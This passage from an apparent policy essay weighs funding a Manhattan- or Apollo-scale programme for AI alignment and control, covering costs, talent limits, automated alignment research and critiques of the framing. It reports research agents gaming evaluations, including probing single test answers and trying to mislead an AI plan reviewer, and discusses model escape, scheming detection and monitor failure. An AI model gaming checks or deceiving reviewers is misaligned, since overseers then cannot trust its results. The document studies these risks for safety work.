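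Each also had a central authority that could choose between technical options. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. NASA, a new civilian agency, ran Apollo from its headquarters and gave most of the work to contractors.

Groves paid for several routes at once because nobody knew which would work. Oak Ridge produced enriched uranium and Hanford produced plutonium, so a failure at one site would still have left a possible bomb. Oak Ridge used three enrichment methods, and in 1945 its managers ran them in sequence, with each plant feeding the next. Los Alamos worked on two bomb designs. The simpler one, the gun design, fired one piece of nuclear material into another. In 1944 the laboratory found that plutonium from Hanford's reactors would start to react too early in a gun and ruin the explosion. It moved most of its effort to the other design,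 implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives. A small team had been studying implosion since 1943, so the laboratory didn't have to start from nothing.

NASA narrowed its options for Apollo much earlier. Its engineers compared three ways of reaching the Moon: one enormous rocket that would fly straight there, a spacecraft assembled in Earth orbit, and a small lander that would separate from a mother ship in lunar orbit. They chose the third in 1962, before building most of the hardware. Developing options in parallel is expensive and makes most sense when calculation and small experiments cannot show which will succeed. Alignment research is closer to the Manhattan Project in this respect, because nobody has shown that any of its main approaches works for a system more capable than its overseers.

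The Manhattan Project and Apollo differed most in secrecy. Groves later wrote that when members of Congress asked about the Manhattan Project, the Secretary of War discouraged them from enquiring further or visiting its sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", although most of Congress knew nothing about the project. Apollo's budget was public, its landings were on live television, and Congress held hearings on the causes of a 1967 fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test.

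A control programme would need some of Apollo's openness and some of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Outsiders have to be able to check claims that a system is safe. But the programme would also produce methods for defeating safeguards, and it would hold the weights of powerful models, which other governments would want to steal.

### Hammond's five functions

Hammond gives the most detailed plan. His project would have five functions:

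1. **Coordination.** The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety rules, to slow the race between them.
2. **Secure data centres.** The government would build and own sites with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet.
3. **Compulsory cooperation.** Companies would have to work together on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models at the secure sites.
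4. **Access for outsiders.** Academics and other independent researchers would be able to study the insides of large models.
5. **A government cloud.** Public agencies would train models for their own use there, which would protect sensitive data and reduce their dependence on companies.

Officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would oversee the companies' joint work. They would sort projects into three tiers, as biological laboratories do. Companies could continue low-risk work freely, such as products based on existing models. For models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centres.

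Hammond wants the government to train models "far more powerful" than companies can afford, including some that may be dangerous, so that researchers can see what such models do years before they reach the market. Researchers would also train some models to misbehave on purpose, an idea he takes from Paul Christiano. The sites he doesn't reserve for secret work would mostly support interpretability research, which he describes as labour-intensive and short of computing power.

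The air gap would have kept the agents in AISI's July incident from reaching outsiders, but it would do less to stop a model from misleading the staff who read its output. The plan also risks making a safety programme the first to create a dangerous superintelligence. Hammond accepts this risk because he would rather find out under controlled conditions whether AI can suddenly leap to superintelligence, and he thinks the result might provide firm grounds for shutting such work down.

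The plan's economics are now more out of date than its logic. Hammond thought that "several billion dollars" would put the government ahead of the market, when the highest estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million. Companies have since trained far stronger models in their own data centres. Several billion dollars would still pay for a great deal of research on those models, but it would no longer be enough to give the government an early look at the models that come next.

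### A project that would not build stronger AI

Of these proposals, the "San Francisco Project" is the closest to the funding argument in its pure form. Salon's *Why we need a “Manhattan Project” for A.I. safety*, written by a sociologist and statistician, proposes that governments pay for an international project "even more ambitious than the Manhattan Project" that works only on safety and alignment. It excludes work on more powerful AI, arguing that such work would make the project another force driving dangerous development.

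The article describes three forms the project could take, but doesn't choose an organisation to run it. One is a single air-gapped site that houses researchers and their computers. Another is a set of large grants to groups of university laboratories, with shared equipment. The third is prize money, perhaps including a billion dollars for a complete solution to the alignment problem.

A prize costs nothing until someone wins it, and officials don't have to guess which approach will succeed. But the judges have to recognise a solution, which is easy for a moon landing and very hard for alignment, since alignment still has no agreed formal definition. Smaller prizes for results that a computer can check, such as a proof about a particular kind of network, would avoid this problem.

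### Many neglected approaches at once

In the Las Vegas Review-Journal, Judd Rosenblatt proposes following the Manhattan Project's example of pursuing several approaches at once. He wants "massively increased funding" for unconventional approaches to alignment that currently get little support, to improve the chance that one succeeds. He addresses the proposal to the Trump administration and expects public and private researchers to share the work, but doesn't name an agency or a budget.

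Funding a variety of approaches raises the chance that at least one will work. If each of 20 approaches had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64%. This estimate is somewhat too optimistic, because approaches to alignment often share assumptions and could all fail for the same reason. Groves's routes also led to a test with an unmistakable result, whereas a funder with 20 approaches to alignment would need some way to tell which ones had worked.

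Rosenblatt wants the project to prioritise both capabilities and alignment, and says that the best alignment research tends to make models more capable. He is partly right, because the reinforcement learning from human ratings that made chatbots follow instructions also made them much more useful. But this overlap makes his proposal ambiguous, because managers under pressure to beat China could count almost any improvement in a model as alignment.

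### The Apollo model

Chessen and Martell compare the two historical programmes most carefully, but the programme they consider would build AGI. They fear that a secret programme could lose public trust and set off a military race with China. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because of its association with weapons.

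The federal government would run their programme, which has seven parts:

- spreading AI through the economy, with education and help for small businesses
- civilian uses such as health care and personalised teaching
- research on alternatives to today's dominant designs
- safety and security research
- a national stock of data
- more energy production, especially nuclear
- diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

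Safety research is one of the seven. They want the government to "invest heavily" in it, partly because serious accidents would destroy trust, but they don't say how much. If Congress gave such a programme the same share of GDP as Apollo, most of the money could go to power stations and data, and control research might get a few per cent. Supporters of the funding argument therefore can't assume that a very large AI programme would include a very large amount of control research.

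Other calls for emergency funding are about different dangers. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, asks the US government for a "crash project" of research, mostly on threats already present or expected within about a year, such as faked videos and manipulation through social media. In a table of remedies, Byrd marks more research only as a "maybe" against the destruction of civilisation, and a pause in development as a "yes".

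| Proposal | Who would run it | Would it build more powerful AI? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Companies, under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency | Yes, in order to study it | Several billion dollars |
| Salon | Governments jointly, through a central site, grants or prizes | No | Not stated, except for a possible $1 billion prize |
| Rosenblatt | The US administration, with public and private researchers | Yes, alongside alignment research | Not stated |
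| Chessen and Martell | The US government, as an open civilian programme | Yes, as its main purpose | No budget, but they put Apollo's equivalent at $100 billion a year |

### What $130 billion a year would buy

None of these proposals contains an itemised budget, but researchers would probably account for only a small share of the spending. Employing 10,000 of them at a generous $1 million each a year, including support staff and offices, would cost $10 billion, or about 8% of $130 billion. As in the historical programmes, most of the remaining money would probably go on equipment, in this case computer chips, data centres and electricity.

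Control research can need a lot of computing power to train model organisms (models with deliberately planted flaws), run tests millions of times, analyse the insides of large models and, increasingly, run AI systems that do some of the research. But the same machines could train a more powerful model. The San Francisco Project is clearly different from Hammond's plan as long as most of the money pays people. At $130 billion a year, even a programme devoted to safety would own one of the world's largest stocks of AI hardware, and only its rules would stop it from joining the race to build more powerful AI.

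### What funders spend now

Until recently, this field received very little money. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts its best guess for all philanthropic funding for AI safety up to mid-2026 at less than $5 billion. Much of that is recent. The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. The foundation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The figure of roughly $100 million a year that Lee and others used for worldwide funding is therefore badly out of date.

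Its largest AI safety grant, worth up to $160 million, went to Resolution, the non-profit that looks for reasons to trust a system before anyone trains it. Of this, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The money pays for researchers, at salaries well above the non-profit norm, for AI models that help with proofs, and for chips for small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution does not plan any large training runs. It also has a small budget for grants to others.

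Another recipient, Redwood Research, which studies how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gets $68 million over three years. The foundation counts Epoch's grant as AI safety spending, but most of Epoch's work is measurement and forecasting, which a strict definition of control research would exclude.

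Smaller funders are growing too. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the forum LessWrong, reports that Longview Philanthropy's published total for AI risk rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June. At that pace it would direct about $350 million in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, plans to give as much as $100 million across all its causes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion in 2026, but that also covers the life sciences, economic effects and community projects. Many of the bulletin's numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

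Governments spend much less. The UK's Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute, has £27 million (about $36 million). It began in July 2025 with £15 million, and new partners added £12 million. More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied in the first round, and 60 received grants. Even if those 60 received all the money, they would average only £450,000 each. The funded work ranges from economists' research on rules and incentives for AI systems to a training algorithm with more predictable results, which physicists at Stanford are developing. Some of the money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

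ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI comes to roughly £17 million a year. The AI Security Institute's budget, which also covers tests of hacking and biological risks, was about £66 million a year in 2025. Allowing for smaller institutes elsewhere, governments probably spend $100 million to $200 million a year on work relevant to control.

The US government has found larger sums for AI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission in July 2026. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which has 278 projects and aims to speed up scientific research with AI, not to make AI controllable.

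The largest gap in the figures is developers' spending on their own safety teams. The leading companies don't publish a comparable number, and their promises are not a reliable guide to what they spend. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Deciding what to count is also hard. Work that makes a model follow instructions is alignment research by most definitions, but a company would pay for it anyway because customers want it.

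### How far this is from 0.4% of GDP

Philanthropic commitments for 2026 add up to about $1.5 billion, excluding the OpenAI Foundation. Government programmes bring the total to roughly $1.7 billion. At $130 billion, a Manhattan-scale programme would be about 75 times as large.

That ratio depends heavily on which spending is counted. Many of the grants run for several years, and some pay for training courses, policy work or forecasting. If half of the money went to technical research and a typical grant lasted two years, spending on that research in 2026 would be nearer $0.5 billion. But the $1.7 billion also leaves out the companies' own spending. As an illustration, not an estimate, if the leading developers employed 1,000 people on control research at $2 million each, including computing power, they would add $2 billion.

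| What counts as current spending | Amount per year | Share of a $130 billion programme | The programme would be larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research only, with grants spread over their duration | about $0.5 billion | 0.4% | 260 times |
| All philanthropic commitments and government programmes | about $1.7 billion | 1.3% | 75 times |
| The same, plus an assumed $2 billion from developers | about $3.7 billion | 3% | 35 times |

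The gap is enormous on any of these counts, but it is much smaller when measured against the Manhattan Project's average annual cost, about $7 billion in 2026 prices. Commitments of $1.7 billion are already about a quarter of that, and philanthropy alone could close much of the remaining gap. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast that the field might soon receive nearly $5 billion a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes. His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

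This money comes largely from people whose fortunes depend on the companies that the research is supposed to check, and it would shrink if AI companies lost much of their value. Chen asked several people in the field how likely the leading developers were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one guessed more than 10%. Public funding would not depend on share prices in the same way, but it would depend on elections.

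Spending on AI infrastructure is far larger. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts of their capital spending for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total of $720–740 billion is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). It equals more than 2% of US GDP, at least five times the share that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak, though some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, and some goes to sites outside the United States.

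The four companies together spend about $2 billion a day, more than philanthropists and governments have committed to AI safety for all of 2026. A programme at 0.4% of GDP would cost about as much as they invest in nine weeks. Fitzgerald expects their investment to reach about $1 trillion in 2027.

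## Whether more money and people would produce more control

Every nine weeks, four companies invest as much as a Manhattan-scale programme would cost in a year, so the money exists. More of it would improve control only if researchers knew how to use it. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, point out that the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission. Ten years later, a programme that peaked at 0.4% of GDP was enough to build one.

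### When a problem is ready for a crash programme

Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell that artificial general intelligence was one Manhattan Project away. They say a technology is on the "runway" when a huge increase in funding could finish it within a few years. It reaches the runway once the problem has a large "surface area", meaning that researchers have divided it into well-defined parts that many people can work on at once. Until then, progress depends on a series of insights from a few people, and hiring thousands more does little to speed it up.

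Governments can misjudge when a problem is understood well enough for a large project to speed up its solution. From 1983 to 1993, the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year pursuing something like general AI. Levin and Maas think the agency wrongly believed it had reached that point.

They suggest six signals that a problem is ready. They wrote about building general AI, and the last column of this table applies their signals to controlling it, which they did not discuss.

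| Signal | Atomic bomb in 1942 | Alignment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can list sub-problems that add up to the goal | Yes: enrichment, reactors, metallurgy, explosives | Only in part: there are many sub-problems, but nobody knows whether solving them would be enough |
| Planners can estimate what more money and equipment will achieve | Very roughly | Only for tasks with a measurable score |
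| Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Largely | Not yet, unless AI can do the research |
| Several routes are open at once | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers find out quickly whether an idea works | For small experiments, but not for a whole bomb | For today's models, but not for a superintelligence |
| Well-informed people act as if the problem is ready | Yes | Increasingly, from a low base |

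On the last signal, Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, which they took as evidence against a runway. The largest technology companies now invest hundreds of billions, so by this measure those companies think *building* advanced AI is on the runway. Funders of alignment research are sending a much weaker signal.

A crash programme needs a theory good enough to plan from. By 1942 physicists had one for the atomic bomb, although their estimates were imprecise. When General Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, they said to within a factor of ten in either direction. But he knew that any bomb would need enriched uranium or plutonium, so he could start building plants to make them.

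Alignment researchers don't know what their equivalent of the Manhattan Project's plants would be. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that the field's core concepts, such as reward hacking, have gaps that the basic concepts of established sciences don't. Resolution, where he is chief scientist, knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. Irving finds some hope in how little people have tried, since the field is at most 25 years old and for most of that time a few researchers worked on a couple of approaches. More money could therefore help researchers find a plan, but the results would be less predictable than if they already had one to carry out.

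The programme also needs a clear test of success. The Manhattan Project had one on 16 July 1945, when it exploded a plutonium bomb. Los Alamos never tested its other design, the uranium gun, as a complete weapon before the US Army Air Forces dropped one on Hiroshima. Its scientists trusted their theory and their tests of the parts. People would need similar confidence in their control of a superintelligence, because a full test could be catastrophic. So far, they have neither a comparable theory nor tests of the parts that reliably predict how the whole will behave.

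### Researchers, founders and grantmakers

Most of the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers were not scientists. At Oak Ridge, young women with a high-school education operated the machines that separated uranium with magnets, and in a trial they produced more than the physicists who had developed the process. Money could buy that kind of labour within months. Control research has so far depended much more on specialists.

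Only roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 at organisations known for it, about twice as many as in 2022. That figure leaves out many academics and others who do relevant work under a different name. The number has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, and at that pace it would reach 10,000 around 2040.

Plenty of people want to join the field. Short training programmes expect to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 researchers in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Most graduates are early in their careers and need supervision that only experienced researchers can give. Irving says the UK's AI Security Institute found talented junior people much easier to hire than senior ones. Resolution names the shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations as one of the bottlenecks in spending money on the field. It admits it may worsen the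 shortage by recruiting the same people, and it does not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring.

The UK's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions, invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and funded 60, which suggests that there is some unused research capacity. These figures don't show how many of the unfunded applicants deserved money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it is now unlikely to run a similar programme this year. Even if it had given all 800 applicants £450,000 each, the highest possible average for the first 60 grants, the total would have been £360 million (about $480 million), or less than 0.4% of one year's spending on a Manhattan-scale programme.

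An essay on the blog The Counterfactual concludes that the AI safety field "can't just pour" billions of dollars into research, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It proposes spending billions on media campaigns and political lobbying instead, because those industries already know how to spend that much.

Even giving the money away takes skilled people. The whole field has 30 to 60 grantmakers, according to the essay, and a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving is titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The foundation's technical team distributed $140 million in a year with three investigators. At that rate, distributing $130 billion in a year would take nearly 2,800 investigators. A government would need fewer, since it could spend most of the money on a few large contracts for data centres, but it would still need people to decide what research to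 do there.

The usual reply is that money can create capacity as well as use it up. The Counterfactual itself suggests paying senior researchers to leave the companies that build advanced AI, where most earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. A Manhattan-scale programme could easily afford such salaries, and hiring them would also take talent away from the race to build more powerful systems. The essay also suggests funding computing clusters for safety work, courses for new grantmakers, and billion-dollar prizes.

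This reply is convincing for a programme several times the size of today's field, but higher salaries can't remove the time needed to train researchers for one 75 times as large. A doctorate takes around five years, and Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two or three. If he is right, a programme that trained thousands of new researchers might be ready too late, though it would be a good investment if AI develops more slowly.

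### Buying research without hiring researchers

With automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work, more money might produce more progress without more people. In one experiment by Anthropic, an AI agent doing alignment research cost about $22 an hour, including computing power. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 45 million hours of work, which is what 23,000 people do in a year.

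Resolution has bet heavily on using AI to do alignment research. It reasons that if AI can eventually match people at most tasks, it can also match them at alignment research, though perhaps not before the systems become misaligned. Two developments persuaded it that it was time to try. Since late 2025, coding agents have been good enough to run experiments by themselves. In 2026, AI models began to settle open problems in mathematics, including by disproving Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane.

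An agent that produces hundreds of ideas a week is useful only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad, and Resolution thinks theory can help. Suppose an agent proposes a new form of debate and claims that honest debaters will win. It can try to prove the claim in a simplified mathematical model of the debate, and a computer can check the proof. The agent can then run debates between small AI models to see whether the honest side wins in practice. A bad idea would have to pass both of these very different tests. Irving also expects theory to be easier to automate than experimental work, because a proof gives a model in training an unambiguous signal of success.

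Someone still has to decide what is worth proving, and Resolution thinks choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Researchers learn this judgment through long experience, and when Resolution launched in June 2026, it thought AI models had much less of it than the best people. It therefore wants experienced researchers to choose the directions, while AI agents do most of the work. It plans to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if the agents can pursue many lines of research successfully. By Levin and Maas's last signal, that success would indicate a growing surface area.

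### What AI researchers achieved in 2026

The $22 figure comes from an April 2026 experiment in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one that makes mistakes. This is a small version of the problem of supervising a superintelligence. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a strong model trained by the weak teacher and one trained on correct answers. If the first gets 60% of answers right and the second gets 80%, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

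Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team then tried one of the leading methods on a full-size commercial model, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they applied it badly, but the result is a reason not to assume that a cheap success on small models will carry over to large ones.

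The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, some changed their answer to only one test question and checked whether their score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents invented training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and checked the model's scores on several public tests. They rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

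The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a goal. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for each fault, taking 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a person. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods for each fault, while each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing the results. It mainly shows that agents can search through many possible methods far more cheaply than people can.

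In the test most relevant to a funding programme, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable commercial model. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training. This is strong evidence that a weaker system can do useful alignment work on its successor, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

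But more agents don't automatically bring more variety. Of the methods agents proposed for flattery, 98% were versions of one published technique. Wen and colleagues found that their agents soon converged on a few ideas unless each began with a different research direction. In the later experiment, giving agents people's ideas as starting points made no difference. Irving expects strongly diminishing returns from spending more on AI models in any one area of research, which is one reason Resolution plans to work on several.

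### Errors that nobody catches

In these experiments, a test score decided whether a method worked, but much of alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria for success. Its main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Irving, who is leading a large bet on automation, co-wrote this warning about how it could fail.

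They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe:

1. People and the current agents study a new, more capable model.
2. They combine their findings into an overall estimate of the chance that the new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal.
3. If the chance is low enough, the developer deploys the new model, which joins the research on its successor.
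4. With each round, agents do more of the work and people do less.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming and do not want to sabotage the research. They argue that the plan could still end with people confidently deploying a dangerous model.

One reason is that researchers can't put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or small models with deliberate flaws. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about what a model would do in that position. If developers train agents on human ratings of such judgments, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that human reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under a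 file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Another reason is that findings can each be correct but together provide much less evidence than they seem to. Suppose assessors begin with even odds that a model is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the results are independent, the odds of honesty become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and so amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 33%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their weights and training, so their errors are probably more alike.

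Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do these fuzzy tasks reliably the first time, because a wrong verdict on a powerful AI could be irreversible. Physicists, by contrast, could safely take decades to discover that light does not travel through an invisible substance called the aether.

They see two ways to achieve that, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check, but they would need a way to know whether the skill carries over. They could also use scalable oversight to break a hard judgment into easier ones. Debate does this well when a claim follows from a chain of logical steps. But a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence, and existing methods don't handle the overlap.

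The argument is persuasive about how automation could fail, but it doesn't establish how likely failure is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could help measure this. Agents could attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so the right answers are known. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with AI help, could try to find them. These experiments would be worth funding early in any large programme, because their results would show how much of the remaining budget it could safely spend on automated research.

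Some of the danger is already visible on scored tasks. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. The researchers reported no method from these attempts as a success. They acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

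### Work that money cannot speed up

Even if every agent were honest and accurate, some research has to happen in order. Los Alamos could not test a plutonium bomb until the reactors at Hanford had made enough plutonium, however many physicists it employed. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much such delays matter. If a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence, and *k* times as many workers divide the rest perfectly, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

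1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Suppose solving alignment would take ten years at today's level of effort. The table shows how long it would take with ten times the effort, 75 times the effort (roughly a Manhattan-scale programme), and unlimited effort.

| Share that must happen in sequence | 10 times the effort | 75 times the effort | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
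| 20% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5 years |

If 20% of the work must be done in sequence, a tenfold increase saves 7.2 years, and a 75-fold increase saves only about eight months more. Those eight months could matter a lot if superintelligence is close, but each would cost far more than each month saved by the tenfold increase. Nobody knows what share of alignment research is sequential. Unless it is very small, the first $15 billion or so a year would achieve most of the possible speedup. The effectiveness of further spending, which Jones's model treats as constant, would then fall steeply.

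AI agents complicate this calculation because they can shorten the sequential steps too. An agent works through the night and can read a colleague's results within seconds, so a chain of ideas that would take people a year might take agents a few weeks. Agents can do less to speed up experiments that are inherently slow. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each one trained for only half an hour. They expect some harder failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, and they expect researchers to need many such runs to see those failures reliably. Tests of a model's abilities usually give faster feedback, so Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

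## Whether the comparison misleads, and the case for limits on building

If money cannot speed up some of the research, developers can still give it more time by building AI more slowly. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), the philosophers Friederich and Dung argue that people often treat "solving the alignment problem", the usual response to the danger of an AI takeover, as a task like building the bomb. They argue that this framing may bias society towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. Their criticism is about how people picture the problem, so it would apply even if nobody had proposed a large budget.

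### Five assumptions about alignment

Friederich and Dung list five assumptions that often come with the framing, and hold that each may be false. The assumptions are that alignment is binary, is a natural kind, is mainly a technical and scientific problem, is realistically achievable, and is clearly operationalisable, meaning that researchers can turn it into something testable.

Alignment is a matter of degree in today's models, because training corrects some of their faults much better than others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, add that how much alignment an operator needs depends on the context. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, warns that comparing AI with nuclear attack encourages "all-or-nothing thinking". But the worst outcome, a system escaping permanently, may still be all or nothing.

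The evidence is mixed on whether alignment is a natural kind, meaning a category that exists however people choose to classify things. Gold is a natural kind because every gold atom has 79 protons, while a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, it also misbehaved in other areas, which suggests that some kinds of bad behaviour have a common cause. But researchers use "alignment" for several aims that can conflict. Byrd, who supports a crash programme, quotes the objection that "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" of what AI safety means, and concludes that the project should start fairly small.

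The third assumption, that the problem is mainly technical, is the easiest to challenge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- A misaligned system takes over.
- Someone uses an aligned system to seize power.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting advanced AI first.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
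- People hand over decisions to AI bit by bit, because their competitors are doing so.

Solving alignment would directly remove only the first danger. It could make the second more likely, because a would-be dictator needs a system that obeys. In the last case, people could lose control even if every system had a working off switch, because they would depend on the systems too much to use it.

Nobody has shown whether a superintelligence can realistically be aligned. The impossibility proofs don't rule out near-complete control of a suitably designed system, but no design yet provides it. Researchers can measure whether a system stops when told to, or how often it cheats, but they have no agreed test for whether it pursues what its developers intend in situations nobody has tried.

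These criticisms weaken some arguments for a large programme more than others. The claim that $130 billion a year will "solve" alignment depends on all five assumptions. The case for funding partial control assumes much less, but it still requires that research can reduce the risk and that funders can tell whether it has.

Friederich and Dung's claim about speed is plausible but hard to test. People who expect engineers to solve alignment in time have less reason to ask for a delay. In July 2023, OpenAI gave its new superalignment team four years to solve the core technical problems, and went on building more capable models. But the same framing can support the opposite policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, treats alignment as a problem to be solved once, thinks nobody is close to solving it, and concludes that development should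 stop. The policy people draw from the framing probably depends on how hard they think the problem is.

### Shifting targets and harmful groups

Großmann goes further and argues that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient. He makes three claims, each of which would matter even if the others were wrong.

Großmann first claims that alignment has no fixed target. Human values differ between people and change over time, and AI may itself change them. If years of talking to chatbots made people more willing to let machines act independently, developers would be judging the machines by standards the machines had helped create. Großmann also objects to calling a system misaligned whenever something goes wrong. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, when that would have seemed entirely helpful. If transformers later caused a disaster, the AI would count as misaligned in retrospect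 under a test based on consequences.

Second, even with a fixed target, there is no general guarantee once a system works in an open-ended environment. Besides the limits on verification and monitoring, Großmann points out that useful and harmful knowledge overlap. In one of his examples, a model that must not attack software is writing a secure chat program. It notices a previously unknown flaw in a popular cryptographic library and avoids the faulty function. Anyone who reads the code and wonders about the workaround may find the flaw.

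Thirdly, aligned systems can do harm together. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics, although the developer had trained the underlying models on the same ethical principles. Agents can also overwhelm institutions with permissible actions, because each one takes them little effort. For example, a public consultation that can handle hundreds of comments may not be able to handle a million. He acknowledges that none of the experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they are not strong enough evidence for the claim.

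Großmann considers several replies. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling suggest aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann agrees that this is more plausible, but says people would have to agree on what makes a process fair. Others say that approximate alignment is good enough, but he answers that rare failures add up. A third reply is that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect of AI, but Großmann responds that this assumes people can identify the catastrophic risks in advance.

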